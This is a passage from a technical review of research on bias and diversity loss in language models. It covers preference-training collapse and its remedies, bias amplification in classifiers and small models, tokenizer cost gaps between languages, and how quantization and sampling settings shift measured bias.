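| Llama-2-7B | 0.1 | 1.53 | 1.33 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.46 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 2.23 | 1.57 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | 1.16 | 0.68 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.97 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1 | 1.17 | 0.89 |

Their headline results, drops from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT, are the largest improvements for each model and come from different settings of β. The remedy reduced the mismatch in all six comparisons, but by as little as 13%, and a large mismatch always remained.

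The measure also misses the exaggeration of majorities. Xiao and colleagues divided the learned rewards by β before computing the target, so a model that sharpened a 70/30 split to nearly 100/0 at β = 0.1 could still count as a perfect match. The tests therefore cover only the skew from the reference model. In the Llama test behind the headline figure, responses also grew from 108 tokens to 254 on average, and their measured entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, which indicates less varied text even though the method is built on an entropy bonus.

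Slocum and colleagues later proposed a more flexible remedy. The KL penalty contains two parts, one that rewards entropy and another (cross-entropy) that pulls the model toward the reference. Standard RLHF gives both the same weight β. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives entropy its own weight α, so the optimum becomes

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) × p(y)^(1/α)

If the reference model gives answer A 90% of the time and 70% of preferences favor A, training with α = 1 and β = 0.1 produces a model that gives A about 74% of the time. Standard training at β = 0.1 would produce a model that gives A more than 99.99% of the time.

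A Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, trained with DPO, wrote stories about doctors that often reused the same name, gender and family relationship to the patient. Soft Preference Learning made the stories more varied and damaged the text much less than raising the sampling temperature did. It also helped on hard mathematics problems when the model had 128 attempts, though ordinary DPO did best on easier ones. Quality still fell when α was too high, and the best settings lay between standard training and full proportionality.

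### Where the argument is weaker

All these formulas describe the exact optimum. Xiao and colleagues assume that the model can represent any distribution and that training finds the best one. Real training often stops early, and they concede that this can reduce the bias, although the target stays skewed. Developers may also implement a different penalty from the one in the theorem. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) found that some ways of estimating the KL term during training are biased. One made training collapse partly or completely at every β tested. Another kept training stable but in effect penalized a different divergence. The formulas therefore show the direction in which training pushes a model, but experiments are needed to measure how far it moves.

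The Bradley-Terry model is another idealization. It cannot represent a group that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It also treats very different populations alike. A 70/30 split may mean that 70% of people firmly prefer A, or that everyone is nearly indifferent and picks A 70% of the time. Raheja and Pochhi cite a result that pairwise comparisons cannot identify such hidden types of annotator, and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary. If the disagreement is mostly random error, favoring the majority helps because it cancels out mistakes. Slocum and colleagues suggest this is one reason full proportionality performed worse in their tests. Raters in their dataset disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that disagreement was probably noise.

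Preference matching also gives a view more probability when it can be worded in more ways. Suppose answer A has a second wording that people like equally well. Matching now divides probability in the ratio 70:70:30, so the view behind A gets 82% instead of 70%, although nobody's opinion has changed. A KL penalty avoids this if the reference model splits A's original probability between the two wordings. Dropping the reference model therefore removes one source of skew but adds another, the number of ways to express each view.

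Matching labelers' preferences is also the wrong target for many questions. If 30% of labelers prefer an incorrect answer to a sum, a model that matched them would give that answer 30% of the time. Xiao and colleagues limit their goal to prompts about opinion or taste, which have no single correct answer. Even for these prompts, the labelers may not represent the public, and a minority preference may itself be a prejudice. Collapse is a bias relative to the labelers' recorded preferences, but whether it is unfair to anyone depends on the question.

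### The rival explanation from typical text

So far the argument has assumed that labelers' choices reflect what they value in an answer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace mode collapse to the preference data instead. They argue that people favor familiar, predictable text, a tendency they call typicality bias, and model the recorded reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + τ ln π_ref(y)

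where τ (written α in their paper) is the weight labelers give to typicality. Substituting this into the optimum gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + τ/β) × e^(r_true(y)/β)

Any positive τ sharpens the reference distribution. If two answers are equally good and the reference distribution splits 60/40 between them, training without typicality bias preserves that split. With τ = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the split becomes about 94/6.

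The value 0.57 comes from a test on 6,874 pairs of responses that human raters scored as equally correct. Zhang and colleagues measured typicality as a response's probability under a base model (one with pretraining only), and found that the more typical response tended to be rated more helpful. A second base model gave a τ of 0.65. In four other preference datasets, the preferred response was the more typical one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. GPT-4, rather than people, annotated one of these four datasets.

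This is good evidence that raters' choices correlate with typicality, but not that typicality causes them. Equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clearer text may also be more predictable. The 94/6 figure is also only illustrative, because Zhang and colleagues estimated τ from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole response.

The two explanations are partly compatible, because typicality bias is a data bias in the preference labels and a small β magnifies it. They differ on what would happen without that bias. Zhang and colleagues' account implies that equally good answers would keep the shares they had in the reference model. The account of Xiao and Slocum's groups implies the same for exact ties, but also that any real majority would still grow out of proportion.

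An experimenter could separate the effects of typicality bias and the training objective by changing the labels and the objective independently. She would first take pairs of equally good answers and assign the preferred label by coin flip, which removes any link with typicality. If standard training then preserved the variety that it destroys with human labels, typicality bias would be the likely cause. She would then assign labels in a 70/30 ratio, still unrelated to typicality. If the model went far beyond 70/30 after starting from a reference model that gave both answers equal probability, the objective would be the cause, and giving entropy a separate weight of 1 should bring the split back to 70/30.

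The existing remedies cannot establish why diversity falls after preference training. Soft Preference Learning changes the objective and keeps the data fixed, but a larger entropy weight also weakens the effect of typicality, so an improvement would not identify the cause. Verbalized sampling, Zhang and colleagues' remedy, asks the model for several answers with their probabilities. In poems, it recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity after DPO, compared with 24% for ordinary prompts. The model had therefore not lost this variety, but the result does not show what suppressed it, because a prompt could recover it whatever the cause.

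Much of the loss of diversity also happens before preference training begins. In the same experiment, on the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 models, diversity under ordinary prompts fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after instruction tuning and 10.8% after DPO. Instruction tuning accounted for 71% of the drop in percentage points, although each stage cut diversity roughly in half. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models asked to choose evenly among options gave the same one in over 94% of calls, and traces this to instruction-focused training. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some model families lose diversity mostly during instruction tuning and others mostly during DPO, and that some models' outputs are more varied than the distribution they should match.

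## Training experiments on fixed data

Researchers have measured how much design choices affect bias by training classifiers and small language models on data whose skew they knew or had set themselves. These choices changed the results considerably, though usually by strengthening or weakening a pattern already in the data.

### Amplification in classifiers

*Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models* (Shah, Schwartz and Hovy, 2019) uses the term overamplification for a skew that arises during learning even when the sample is representative and the labels are correct. It cites a set of captioned images in which 58% of the captions about a person in a kitchen mention a woman. Standard models trained on these images predicted a woman 63% of the time.

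A classifier can amplify a skew simply by making its best guess. If it can detect a kitchen in a picture but cannot make out the person, its best guess is "woman". Giving that answer every time turns 58% women into 100%, much as preference collapse turns a majority into a certainty. The classifier needs to rely less on the kitchen when the person is easier to recognize.

In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) tested this idea with artificial groups. They randomly divided everyday image categories into a positive and a negative class, then inverted some of the images to create two groups, inverted and normal. In one version, they inverted 20% of the positive images and 80% of the negative ones, so a network could guess the class correctly 80% of the time just from whether an image was inverted.

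When inversion had no link to class, the networks did not amplify bias. When the link was partial, they usually exaggerated it, by an amount that depended on the design. Amplification was high in networks with very little capacity, fell as capacity grew, and rose again in the largest. It was also strongest early in training, when the networks had learned to recognize inversion but not yet the objects. When Hall and colleagues made inversion the class and the object the group, the networks instead dampened the bias early in training. Overconfidence was only weakly related to amplification.

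The most accurate setting did not always amplify bias the least. Weight decay, which discourages large weights, gave the highest accuracy at about 0.00019 and the least amplification at about 0.00052, so a developer who tuned only for accuracy would have accepted some avoidable bias. But as in Hooker's examples, the design choice only enlarged a skew already in the data.

### What balancing removes

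If amplification requires a correlation, removing the correlation should help. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Balancing out Bias*, trained classifiers to identify which of 28 professions a biography described. They measured the difference in recall between women and men for each profession, then combined these differences across professions. For surgeons, this is the difference between the share of female surgeons whom the classifier recognized as surgeons and the same share for male surgeons.

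| Training data | Examples | Accuracy | Recall gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 257,000 | 82.3% | 16.0 |
| Equal weight for women and men overall | 257,000 | 82.3% | 15.6 |
| Equal numbers within each profession, by discarding examples | 37,000 | 79.4% | 9.7 |
| Equal weight within each profession, keeping every example | 257,000 | 75.7% | 13.9 |
| Equal weight for every combination of gender and profession | 257,000 | 74.7% | 7.4 |

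Balancing the overall numbers barely changed the gap, because they were already nearly equal. Balancing within professions reduced the gap by about 40% when Han and colleagues discarded examples, but by only 13% when they reweighted them. Both methods are meant to produce the same balance, so how a developer achieves it also matters.

No method closed the gap. The remaining gap cannot all be attributed to the learning algorithm, because the classifiers used text representations from BERT, an older language model. Han and colleagues balanced the biographies but not BERT's training text.

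Han and colleagues' second dataset consisted of tweets, half in African American English and half in Standard American English. Half were happy and half were sad, but 40% of the tweets were happy and in African American English, 40% were sad and in Standard American English, and the other two combinations made up 10% each. The researchers compared a standard classifier with a gated one, which receives the tweet author's group as an input and has a separate component for each group. The table shows the recall gap in points.

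| | Standard classifier | Gated classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Skewed combinations | 31.0 | 65.2 |
| Balanced combinations | 21.5 | 13.8 |

With skewed data, the gate widened the gap by 34.2 points, making it the largest of the four combinations of data and design. With balanced data, the gate narrowed the gap by 7.7 points, making it the smallest. The interaction effect is the difference between these changes, 41.9 points, so the share of the gap attributed to data or to design would depend heavily on which was changed first. Enlarging the standard classifier to about the size of the gated one left its gap at about 31 points, which rules out size as the explanation.

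### Injecting stereotypes into language models

In *From n-gram to Attention*, Kabir, Tahsin and Ananiadou (2025) moved from classification to text prediction, training 81 n-gram models and 162 small transformers. An n-gram model predicts each word from counts of what followed the preceding *n* − 1 words in its training text, so a 2-gram model uses one word of context and a 6-gram model uses five.

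Kabir and colleagues trained each model on about 1.5 million sentences from the 2018, 2020 or 2024 edition of English Wikipedia. They added none, a third or all of a set of 1,000 stereotyped sentences written by GPT-4o. The full set was only 0.07% of the training data. They scored each model on CrowS-Pairs, where a score of 50% means no overall preference for stereotypes.

The table averages their results across settings. Sparse attention differs from the ordinary kind in that it can ignore a token completely.

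| Model type | No added stereotypes | One third | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n-gram | 42% | 43% | 42% |
| Small transformer, ordinary attention | 42% | 48% | 48% |
| Small transformer, sparse attention | 47% | 49% | 51% |
| Larger transformer (GPT-2 design) | 51% | 50% | 49% |

A tiny number of stereotyped sentences affected the small transformers but barely changed the n-gram models. A plausible reason is that n-gram models learn only exact sequences of words, whereas transformers can apply what they learn from one sentence to others with similar wording. Since the training text was the same, the difference must come from the type of model and how it learns.

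The size of the response is less certain. With ordinary attention, the whole increase came from the first third of the added sentences. The GPT-2 models, which had 12 to 14 million parameters, showed a two-point decline, which is smaller than the typical variation among them and may be noise. Kabir and colleagues take those models' stability as a sign that larger models are more robust.

In n-gram models with Laplace smoothing, a simple way to give unseen sequences some probability, the share of stereotyped choices fell as context length increased, from 51% for 2-gram models to 41% for 4-gram and 26% for 6-gram models. Kabir and colleagues suggest that longer contexts produced an anti-stereotypical bias or made the models unstable.

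Another possible explanation is that the scoring rule counts a tie as a choice against the stereotype. Few five-word contexts in a test sentence will have appeared in the training text, and Laplace smoothing gives every word the same probability after an unseen context, so two sentences of equal length can tie exactly. If about half the pairs tied and the rest split evenly, the score would be close to 26%. With Kneser-Ney smoothing, which falls back on shorter contexts and should produce fewer ties, the score stayed between 48% and 50% at every length.

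Among the transformers, the number of layers and the number of attention heads (parallel attention units) had no detectable effect. The Wikipedia edition mattered more. For transformers with ordinary attention and no added stereotypes, the score rose from 34% with the 2018 text to 47% with the 2020 text. Three separate samples of the 2020 text, each with the same stereotypes added, gave similar scores, so the rise probably isn't due to which sentences happened to be sampled. It may not be due to social change either, since the average sentence was 22 words long in the 2018 text and 29 in the 2020 text.

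Stereotypes about sexual orientation scored highest in every type of model, and stereotypes about nationality scored lowest. Kabir and colleagues describe the high scores as amplification, but did not compare the scores with the strength of the same stereotypes in the training text. The similar ranking across different architectures could come from the training text or from the wording of the test.

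### Swapping instruction data between models

Kabir and colleagues studied only pretraining. Itzhak and colleagues ran a cross-tuning experiment to test how much instruction tuning can change the biases a model has after pretraining. Their experiment is the main evidence against attributing much of the bias to later training stages. It covered 32 cognitive biases, systematic errors of judgment known from psychology. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked a model what share of a resource to allocate, with or without first asking whether it would allocate more than 74%. Scores ran from −1 to 1, with positive scores indicating the usual human error.

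Itzhak and colleagues used two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. The released version of OLMo had been tuned on the Tulu-2 instruction dataset, and the released version of T5 on Flan. The researchers tuned each pretrained model on each dataset separately, with three random seeds per combination, to produce 12 new models. The table shows the average scores for one form of belief bias, the tendency to judge a logical argument by whether its conclusion sounds believable.

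| | Tuned on Tulu-2 | Tuned on Flan |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| T5-11B | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Switching the instruction data changed the score by at most 0.03, compared with about 0.3 for switching the pretrained model. Itzhak and colleagues chose this bias because the released models differed on it, so the contrast is larger than it would be for a typical bias.

Before instruction tuning, both models scored near zero on this test (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5). The difference appeared only after tuning, with either set of instructions. Itzhak and colleagues interpret this as tuning bringing out a latent bias. The result also means that pretraining alone was not sufficient to produce the observed bias.

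To compare all 32 biases at once, they treated each model's scores as a point in 32-dimensional space. Models with the same pretrained base were on average 11% closer to each other than to the rest, and models with the same instruction data were 4% closer. The silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separated clusters and about 0 for overlapping ones, was 0.104 when they grouped models by base and 0.028 when they grouped them by instruction data. Pretraining mattered more, but even models with the same base formed only loose clusters. Instruction data also had a statistically significant effect in a finer analysis of the scores for individual scenarios.

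Some of the variation in bias scores comes from the random seed. OLMo tuned on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status quo bias in three runs that differed only in seed. Averaging over seeds brought the scores closer to those of the original released models, but the correlation was still only moderate (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5).

The tuning method could also have exaggerated the influence of pretraining. To save money, Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains small additions to them. They therefore checked six models that other developers had fully tuned from Llama-2-7B or Mistral-7B, and these also grouped by pretrained base.

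These results don't isolate the effect of the pretraining data, because OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and objective. OLMo learned to predict the next token, whereas T5 learned to fill in missing passages. "Pretraining" here therefore means the data, architecture and objective together. Llama-2 and Mistral are more alike in design, so architecture is a less likely explanation for the differences between them, but their training recipes also differ.

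To isolate the effect of training data, an experiment must train the same architecture on different corpora, as Yahia and colleagues did in their comparison of 25 models. A model trained on one corpus scored 61.0% on StereoSet, a model trained on a second scored 61.9%, and a model trained on three parts of the second to one part of the first scored 63.5%. The model trained on the mixture was more biased than either of the others, so a corpus does not contribute a fixed amount of bias. The differences were also small, and models trained on different data mostly had similar profiles across types of bias. This may be because large collections of web text contain much the same stereotypes.

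The cross-tuning results also provide little evidence about where stereotyping of social groups comes from. The benchmark included a stereotyping test, but its average score was between −0.06 and 0.02 for every combination of model and instructions, so there was too little stereotyping to trace to a source.

### Tokenizers and the price of a language

A tokenizer can disadvantage people even if the model treats every group alike. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighboring pair in a sample of text until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common English words become single tokens, while a word in a script that was rare in the sample may remain split into many tokens.

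In 2023, Petrov and colleagues found that some languages needed up to 15 times as many tokens as others for the same content, and Ahia and colleagues linked such differences to the prices of commercial models. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) measured newer tokenizers on 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The table gives token counts relative to English for two OpenAI tokenizers.

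| Language | 2023 tokenizer | 2024 tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1.47 | 1.23 |
| Hindi | 5.41 | 1.53 |
| Tamil | 9.55 | 2.31 |
| Yoruba | 4.63 | 3.14 |
| Vietnamese | 4.45 | 3.56 |
| Amharic | 9.99 | 6.76 |

Hindi and Tamil improved far more than Yoruba and Vietnamese, although the last two use the Latin alphabet. In *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, Roy, Roy and Patel (2026) likewise found that Yoruba had the highest ratio of the languages they tested with GPT-4o's tokenizer. They suggest accent marks and the choice of training text as other possible causes.

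Suppose a company runs a help service that handles a million exchanges a month. In English, each exchange has 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of output. The prices are $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the figures that Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, uses for GPT-5. If the 2024 ratios apply to these conversations and the model produces 100 tokens per second, the same service would compare as follows:

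| | English | Hindi | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per exchange | 1,500 | 2,295 | 10,140 |
| Monthly cost | $7,500 | $11,475 | $50,700 |
| Time to write one answer | 5 seconds | 7.7 seconds | 33.8 seconds |
| English-equivalent capacity of a 128,000-token context window | 128,000 | 83,700 | 18,900 |

The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once, so the Amharic service would also lose the earlier parts of a conversation much sooner. These are allocative harms, and they occur even if the answers are equally good.

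Somide's own cost estimates are less reliable because they compare tokens per word instead of tokens for the same text, and the amount of meaning in a word varies by language. With the same 2024 tokenizer, Somide's ratio is 2.26 for Zulu and 1.35 for Hausa, while Câmara's is 1.62 for Zulu and 2.15 for Hausa. The two studies used different texts, but that alone is unlikely to reverse the order of the languages.

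Pricing rules can widen the cost gap between languages. Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, simulated an AI agent that resends its whole history at each turn, using Google's prices for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The price per input token doubles once a prompt exceeds 200,000 tokens. French needed 1.41 times as many tokens as English, so the French conversation crossed the threshold at turn 29 and the English one at turn 41. Between those turns, each French request cost 2.8 times as much as the English equivalent.

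Serval also tested the cause by training tokenizers with the same algorithm, the same 50,000-token vocabulary and the same amount of parliamentary text, varying only the share of French. With no French in the training data, a French text needed about 1.82 times as many tokens as its English equivalent. With 25% French, the ratio fell to 1.17. Raising the share from 25% to 75% reduced the number of French tokens by only another 2.3% and increased the number of English tokens by 3.8%.

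In that experiment, the disparity came from the data used to build the tokenizer, which may differ from the data used to train the model. A developer cannot easily change the vocabulary after the model is trained, and for a firm that only rents the model, the disparity is fixed.

Current tokenizers make different trade-offs between languages. In Serval's tests on news articles, the tokenizer from the French company Mistral had the lowest ratio for French, 1.31, and the highest for Khmer, 14.32. Google's Gemma 3 tokenizer had ratios of 1.41 for French and 2.43 for Khmer. With DeepSeek's tokenizer, Simplified Chinese used 5% fewer tokens than English. Part of the difference between languages comes from text length, since the French translations had 18% more characters than the English originals.

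### From small models to frontier models

Researchers can measure tokenizer effects directly on models in commercial use. Serval counted tokens for such models and found that French required 45% more tokens than English in recent Claude models. For the other effects, researchers have to judge whether a result from a small model would hold in a much larger one.

The early rise in stereotype scores that Yahia and colleagues found in OLMo 2 1B also appeared in the 7B version and in the 13B version, the largest they tested. They varied the training data only in 1B models.

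The size of an effect is harder to extrapolate. In Hall and colleagues' image classifiers, amplification first fell and then rose with capacity, so a trend measured on one side of the minimum would predict the wrong direction on the other. In Kabir and colleagues' experiment, injected stereotypes affected the small transformers but barely changed the somewhat larger GPT-2 models. The amount of data also matters. With 2,000 training sentences, half of them stereotyped, the models still had low bias scores, apparently because they had too little text to learn the language.

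The tests also change with scale. Early checkpoints in Yahia and colleagues' study often could not give a valid answer to a multiple-choice question, even after five examples, so the researchers relied on sentence probabilities. Frontier models have had extensive instruction and preference training, and people encounter them through their answers. Assigning a higher probability to one sentence than another may not predict how such a model treats a job applicant.

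Small models are most useful for testing general claims. Han and colleagues used a small classifier to refute the claim that equal group sizes guarantee equal results, which takes only one counterexample. Estimating the effect of injected stereotypes on a frontier model would require a series of models that share data and design but differ in size, with several seeds at each size. If the effect shrank steadily as model size increased, a lab would have some reason to expect a small effect in its largest model. If the effect changed direction between sizes, the lab would have to test the large model itself.

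## Compression and sampling experiments on fixed weights

Causes of bias are easier to test after training, because researchers can run the same weights on the same questions under different settings. Most of these experiments change either the precision of the weights or the rule for choosing words from the model's probabilities.

### How rounding can change an answer

Developers usually release a model with 16 bits per weight. Quantization replaces each weight with a small integer, and a group of weights (often 64 or 128) shares one scale for converting the integers back. In a common version, the scale for *b* bits is

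s = max|w| / (2^(b−1) − 1)

At 4 bits, the integers run from −7 to 7. Suppose a group has four weights, 0.70, 0.33, −0.12 and 0.04. The scale is 0.70 / 7 = 0.1, the integers are 7, 3, −1 and 0, and the model computes with 0.70, 0.30, −0.10 and 0. The last column of the table shows an answer's score, calculated by multiplying the weights by inputs of 1, 2, 1 and 3 and adding the results.

| Precision | Weights the model computes with | Score |
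|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70, 0.33, −0.12, 0.04 | 1.36 |
| 8 bits | 0.70, 0.331, −0.121, 0.039 | 1.36 |
| 4 bits | 0.70, 0.30, −0.10, 0 | 1.20 |
| 3 bits | 0.70, 0.23, −0.23, 0 | 0.93 |

Rounding to 4 bits changes which answer wins if a rival answer scores 1.30, but even rounding to 3 bits makes no difference if the rival scores 0.50. One unusually large weight also makes the rounding of nearby weights less precise. If the first weight were 2.80, the 4-bit scale would be 0.4 and the two smallest weights would both become zero.

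### Answers that flip while the total stays still

Hua and colleagues looked for such changes in ten instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They compressed each model in five ways, one at 8 bits and four at 4 bits, and tested the originals and the 50 compressed versions on about 85,000 questions from 13 bias datasets. Nine datasets had fixed answer options, and the researchers took the option with the highest average probability per token as the model's answer. For the other four, the models wrote text and a classifier judged whether it was harmful.

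Even where the total bias score did not change significantly, 13–14% of answers flipped between biased and unbiased on two multiple-choice datasets, and 21% did on a set of five-turn conversations. The 21% is less certain because it depends on the classifier. A graduate student who checked 200 pairs of responses from three of the text datasets agreed with only 64% of the changes the classifier had flagged.

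As in the rounding example, close decisions changed most often, with uncertain answers flipping 3 to 11 times as often as confident ones. On BBQ, a benchmark of questions about two people from different social groups, 21% of uncertain answers flipped, compared with 6% of confident ones. To check whether uncertainty was a cause, Hua and colleagues tuned a small Qwen model to be more or less certain before compressing it. More uncertainty led to more flips, although the tuning may also have changed the model in other ways.

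Precision mattered more than model size. At 8 bits, about 2% of total bias scores changed significantly, compared with 9–13% for the 4-bit methods. The 14-billion-parameter model was no more stable than the smallest.

The totals stayed flat partly because biased answers increased for some groups and decreased for others. The largest change for a single group was an 18.6-point rise in biased answers about men in a compressed Qwen model. Biased answers about women rose by 17.0 points in the same model, so it got worse on gender questions generally, not just on those about men.

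Flips that cancel out are arbitrary rather than systematically skewed. They still matter to a firm that audits a model and then compresses it, because the audit no longer describes how the model treats a particular case. The audit may also fail to identify which model is better after compression. On the conversation dataset, 4-bit rounding moved one Qwen model from fifth place to first and a Llama model from second to fourth.

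### Whether compression pushes toward stereotypes

*Quantization Undoes Alignment* (Rath and Maliakkal, May 2026) reaches a less neutral conclusion. It tested three models at 16, 8, 6, 4 and 3 bits on 12,148 BBQ questions whose context does not contain the answer, so the correct response is always "unknown". It ran each question five times and counted how many questions with no stereotyped answers at full precision had at least one after compression.

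| Model | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% |

Perplexity, the usual check on a compressed model, predicted these changes poorly. At 3-bit precision, it rose by 10% for Mistral and 28% for Qwen, yet the share of questions with newly stereotyped answers was about three times as high for Mistral as for Qwen.

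The count can only go up, however, because it starts from questions with no stereotyped answers. The models sampled their answers with some randomness, so five fresh runs of an uncompressed model would probably also produce a few stereotyped answers, and Rath and Maliakkal report no such control. The missing control matters most for the 8-bit figures, which are small. At 3 bits, the stereotyped share fell from 95.8% to 70.6% on questions that had mostly drawn stereotyped answers before compression.

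The overall shares of answers are more informative. Rath and Maliakkal report the first two rows below. The third is the remainder, because each question has three options.

| Answer | Full precision | 3 bits | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped | 17.5% | 24.2% | +6.7 |
| "Unknown" | 76.4% | 63.1% | −13.3 |
| Anti-stereotyped | 6.1% | 12.7% | +6.6 |

Rath and Maliakkal conclude that compression weakens a model's trained ability to withhold judgment, so that it falls back on stereotypes from pretraining. The numbers fit the weakened ability well, but not the return to stereotypes. The answers that stopped being "unknown" split almost evenly between the stereotyped person and the other one, whereas at full precision stereotyped answers had been nearly three times as common as answers naming the other person. On average, the models seem to have been guessing more. Mistral may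 be an exception, since its stereotyped answers passed one-third, the rate expected from random choice.

This change would barely show in the BBQ score that Hua and colleagues use. That score equals the share of stereotyped answers minus the share of anti-stereotyped ones, which is 11.4 points at full precision and 11.5 at 3 bits. The choice of metric could therefore account for much of the disagreement.

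The results also depend on how the models' answers are read. Rath and Maliakkal had the models generate a letter. Hua and colleagues compared the probabilities of the full options, and on BBQ this gave "unknown" almost no probability even before compression, so compression could hardly make that answer less common. This is only part of the explanation, because another of their datasets scores how often a model declines to choose, and the significant changes there also went in both directions.

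Bit level probably explains some of the remaining difference between the two studies. Hua and colleagues did not test below 4 bits, and the largest effects in the May paper appear at 3 bits. Differences between models can't explain everything, since both studies included Qwen2.5-7B, the most stable of the three models in the May paper.

*How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2025) varied all three factors. The table shows two of its four models under one compression method. The first measure is BBQ's bias score for generated answers, and a higher score means more stereotyped answers. The second is the share of sentence pairs in which the model assigned a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence, with 50% being neutral.

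| Model and measure | Original | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, generated answers | 3.8 | 7.0 | 13.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sentence probabilities | 73.4% | 72.9% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, generated answers | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, sentence probabilities | 74.8% | 75.1% | 73.3% |

Compressing Llama to 3 bits more than tripled the bias measured in its generated answers but reduced the bias measured from sentence probabilities. Marcuzzi and colleagues trust the generated answers, because compression lowered the probability of both kinds of sentence being compared, which suggests that the model became more uncertain rather than fairer. Compression also badly damaged Llama, whose accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 63% to 43%. Qwen hardly changed on either bias measure.

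The effect of compression on measured bias therefore depends on the model, the bit level and the metric, and the claim that compression generally amplifies stereotypes is too strong. There is better evidence that compression makes models less likely to withhold judgment. Marcuzzi and colleagues also found that models chose "prefer not to answer" less often under stronger compression when asked to choose between groups. But their two measures came from different benchmarks. A cleaner test would apply both measures to the same questions, on the same compressed models.

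### Fair-GPTQ, a method that rounds with bias in mind

Rounding weights inevitably introduces some error, but a developer can choose which errors to tolerate. GPTQ, a widely used method, runs sample texts through each layer and picks rounded weights that keep the layer's output close to the original. After rounding each column of weights, it adjusts the weights it hasn't rounded yet to compensate.

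Proskurina, Metzler and Velcin (2025), in *Fair-GPTQ*, add a term for bias. Their sample texts are pairs of sentences, one stereotyped and one anti-stereotyped. If X₀ and X₁ are a layer's inputs for the two sentences, W its original weights and W′ its rounded weights, the method minimizes

‖WX₀ − W′X₀‖² + ‖WX₁ − W′X₁‖² + α‖W′(X₀ − X₁)‖²

The first two terms preserve the layer's output for each sentence. The third, weighted by α, penalizes any difference between the outputs for the two sentences. Because it penalizes the whole difference, not just the part that rounding added, the method can make a compressed model less biased than the original.

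It sometimes does. The table shows how often 4-bit models with α = 0.1 correctly answered "unknown" on UnQover, another set of questions that can't be answered from the context given.

| Model | Original | GPTQ | Fair-GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 35.6% | 33.3% | 58.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 30.1% | 14.0% | 26.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 71.7% | 73.6% |
| Qwen3-8B (base) | 66.7% | 70.1% | 77.8% |
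| Mistral-7B (base) | 24.9% | 27.6% | 26.7% |

With this method, Mistral-7B-Instruct scored a modest 1.7 points lower on a commonsense reasoning test than with GPTQ, and it ran just as fast, at more than twice the speed of the original model. When Proskurina and colleagues paired unrelated sentences as a control, bias did not fall, so the improvement depends on the contrast between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped text.

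The benefits vary a good deal between benchmarks. Ordinary GPTQ more than halved Llama's score on UnQover but raised its score on BBQ's ambiguous questions from 38% to 49%. Fair-GPTQ added less than a point to that BBQ score. In OPT-6.7B, an older model, bias on questions with a clear answer fell for nationality, gender and religion but rose for disability and race.

A developer would also have to test several penalty strengths (α) on the intended task. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, an α of 0.25 raised the UnQover score to 75%, but 0.5 brought it back down to 40% and hurt reasoning.

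### Temperature and truncation in ordinary models

An ordinary language model generates text from left to right, one token at a time. At a temperature of 1 with no truncation, the sampler picks each token with the probability the model assigns it, so over many runs the outputs match the model's distribution. Sampling this way adds no bias beyond what the model already has.

Sampling at temperature *T* raises each probability to the power 1/T before the draw. The penalty strength β causes the same sharpening in preference training, but a user can often change the temperature with a slider. Top-p truncation keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. The table shows the chance of drawing the less likely of two options.

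| Model's own probability | T = 2 | T = 0.5 | T near 0 | T = 1, top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 45% | 31% | 0% | 40% |
| 20% | 33% | 6% | 0% | 20% |
| 8% | 23% | 0.8% | 0% | 0% |

Low temperatures make all the less likely options rarer, whereas truncation removes only the least likely. In a story about a plumber, where the options are "he" and "she", either setting can remove women from the output even though the model assigns "she" a reasonable probability.

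A bias score that pools results across occupations can miss this loss of variety. Che and colleagues had an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B, write stories about people in 60 occupations. Women were the main characters in 78.6% of the stories at a temperature of 1, and in 81.7% when the model always took the most probable token. The overall share barely changed, but in the second condition a given prompt produces the same story every time, so each prompt's main characters were all of one gender. A writer who asked for twenty stories about a plumber would notice the difference.

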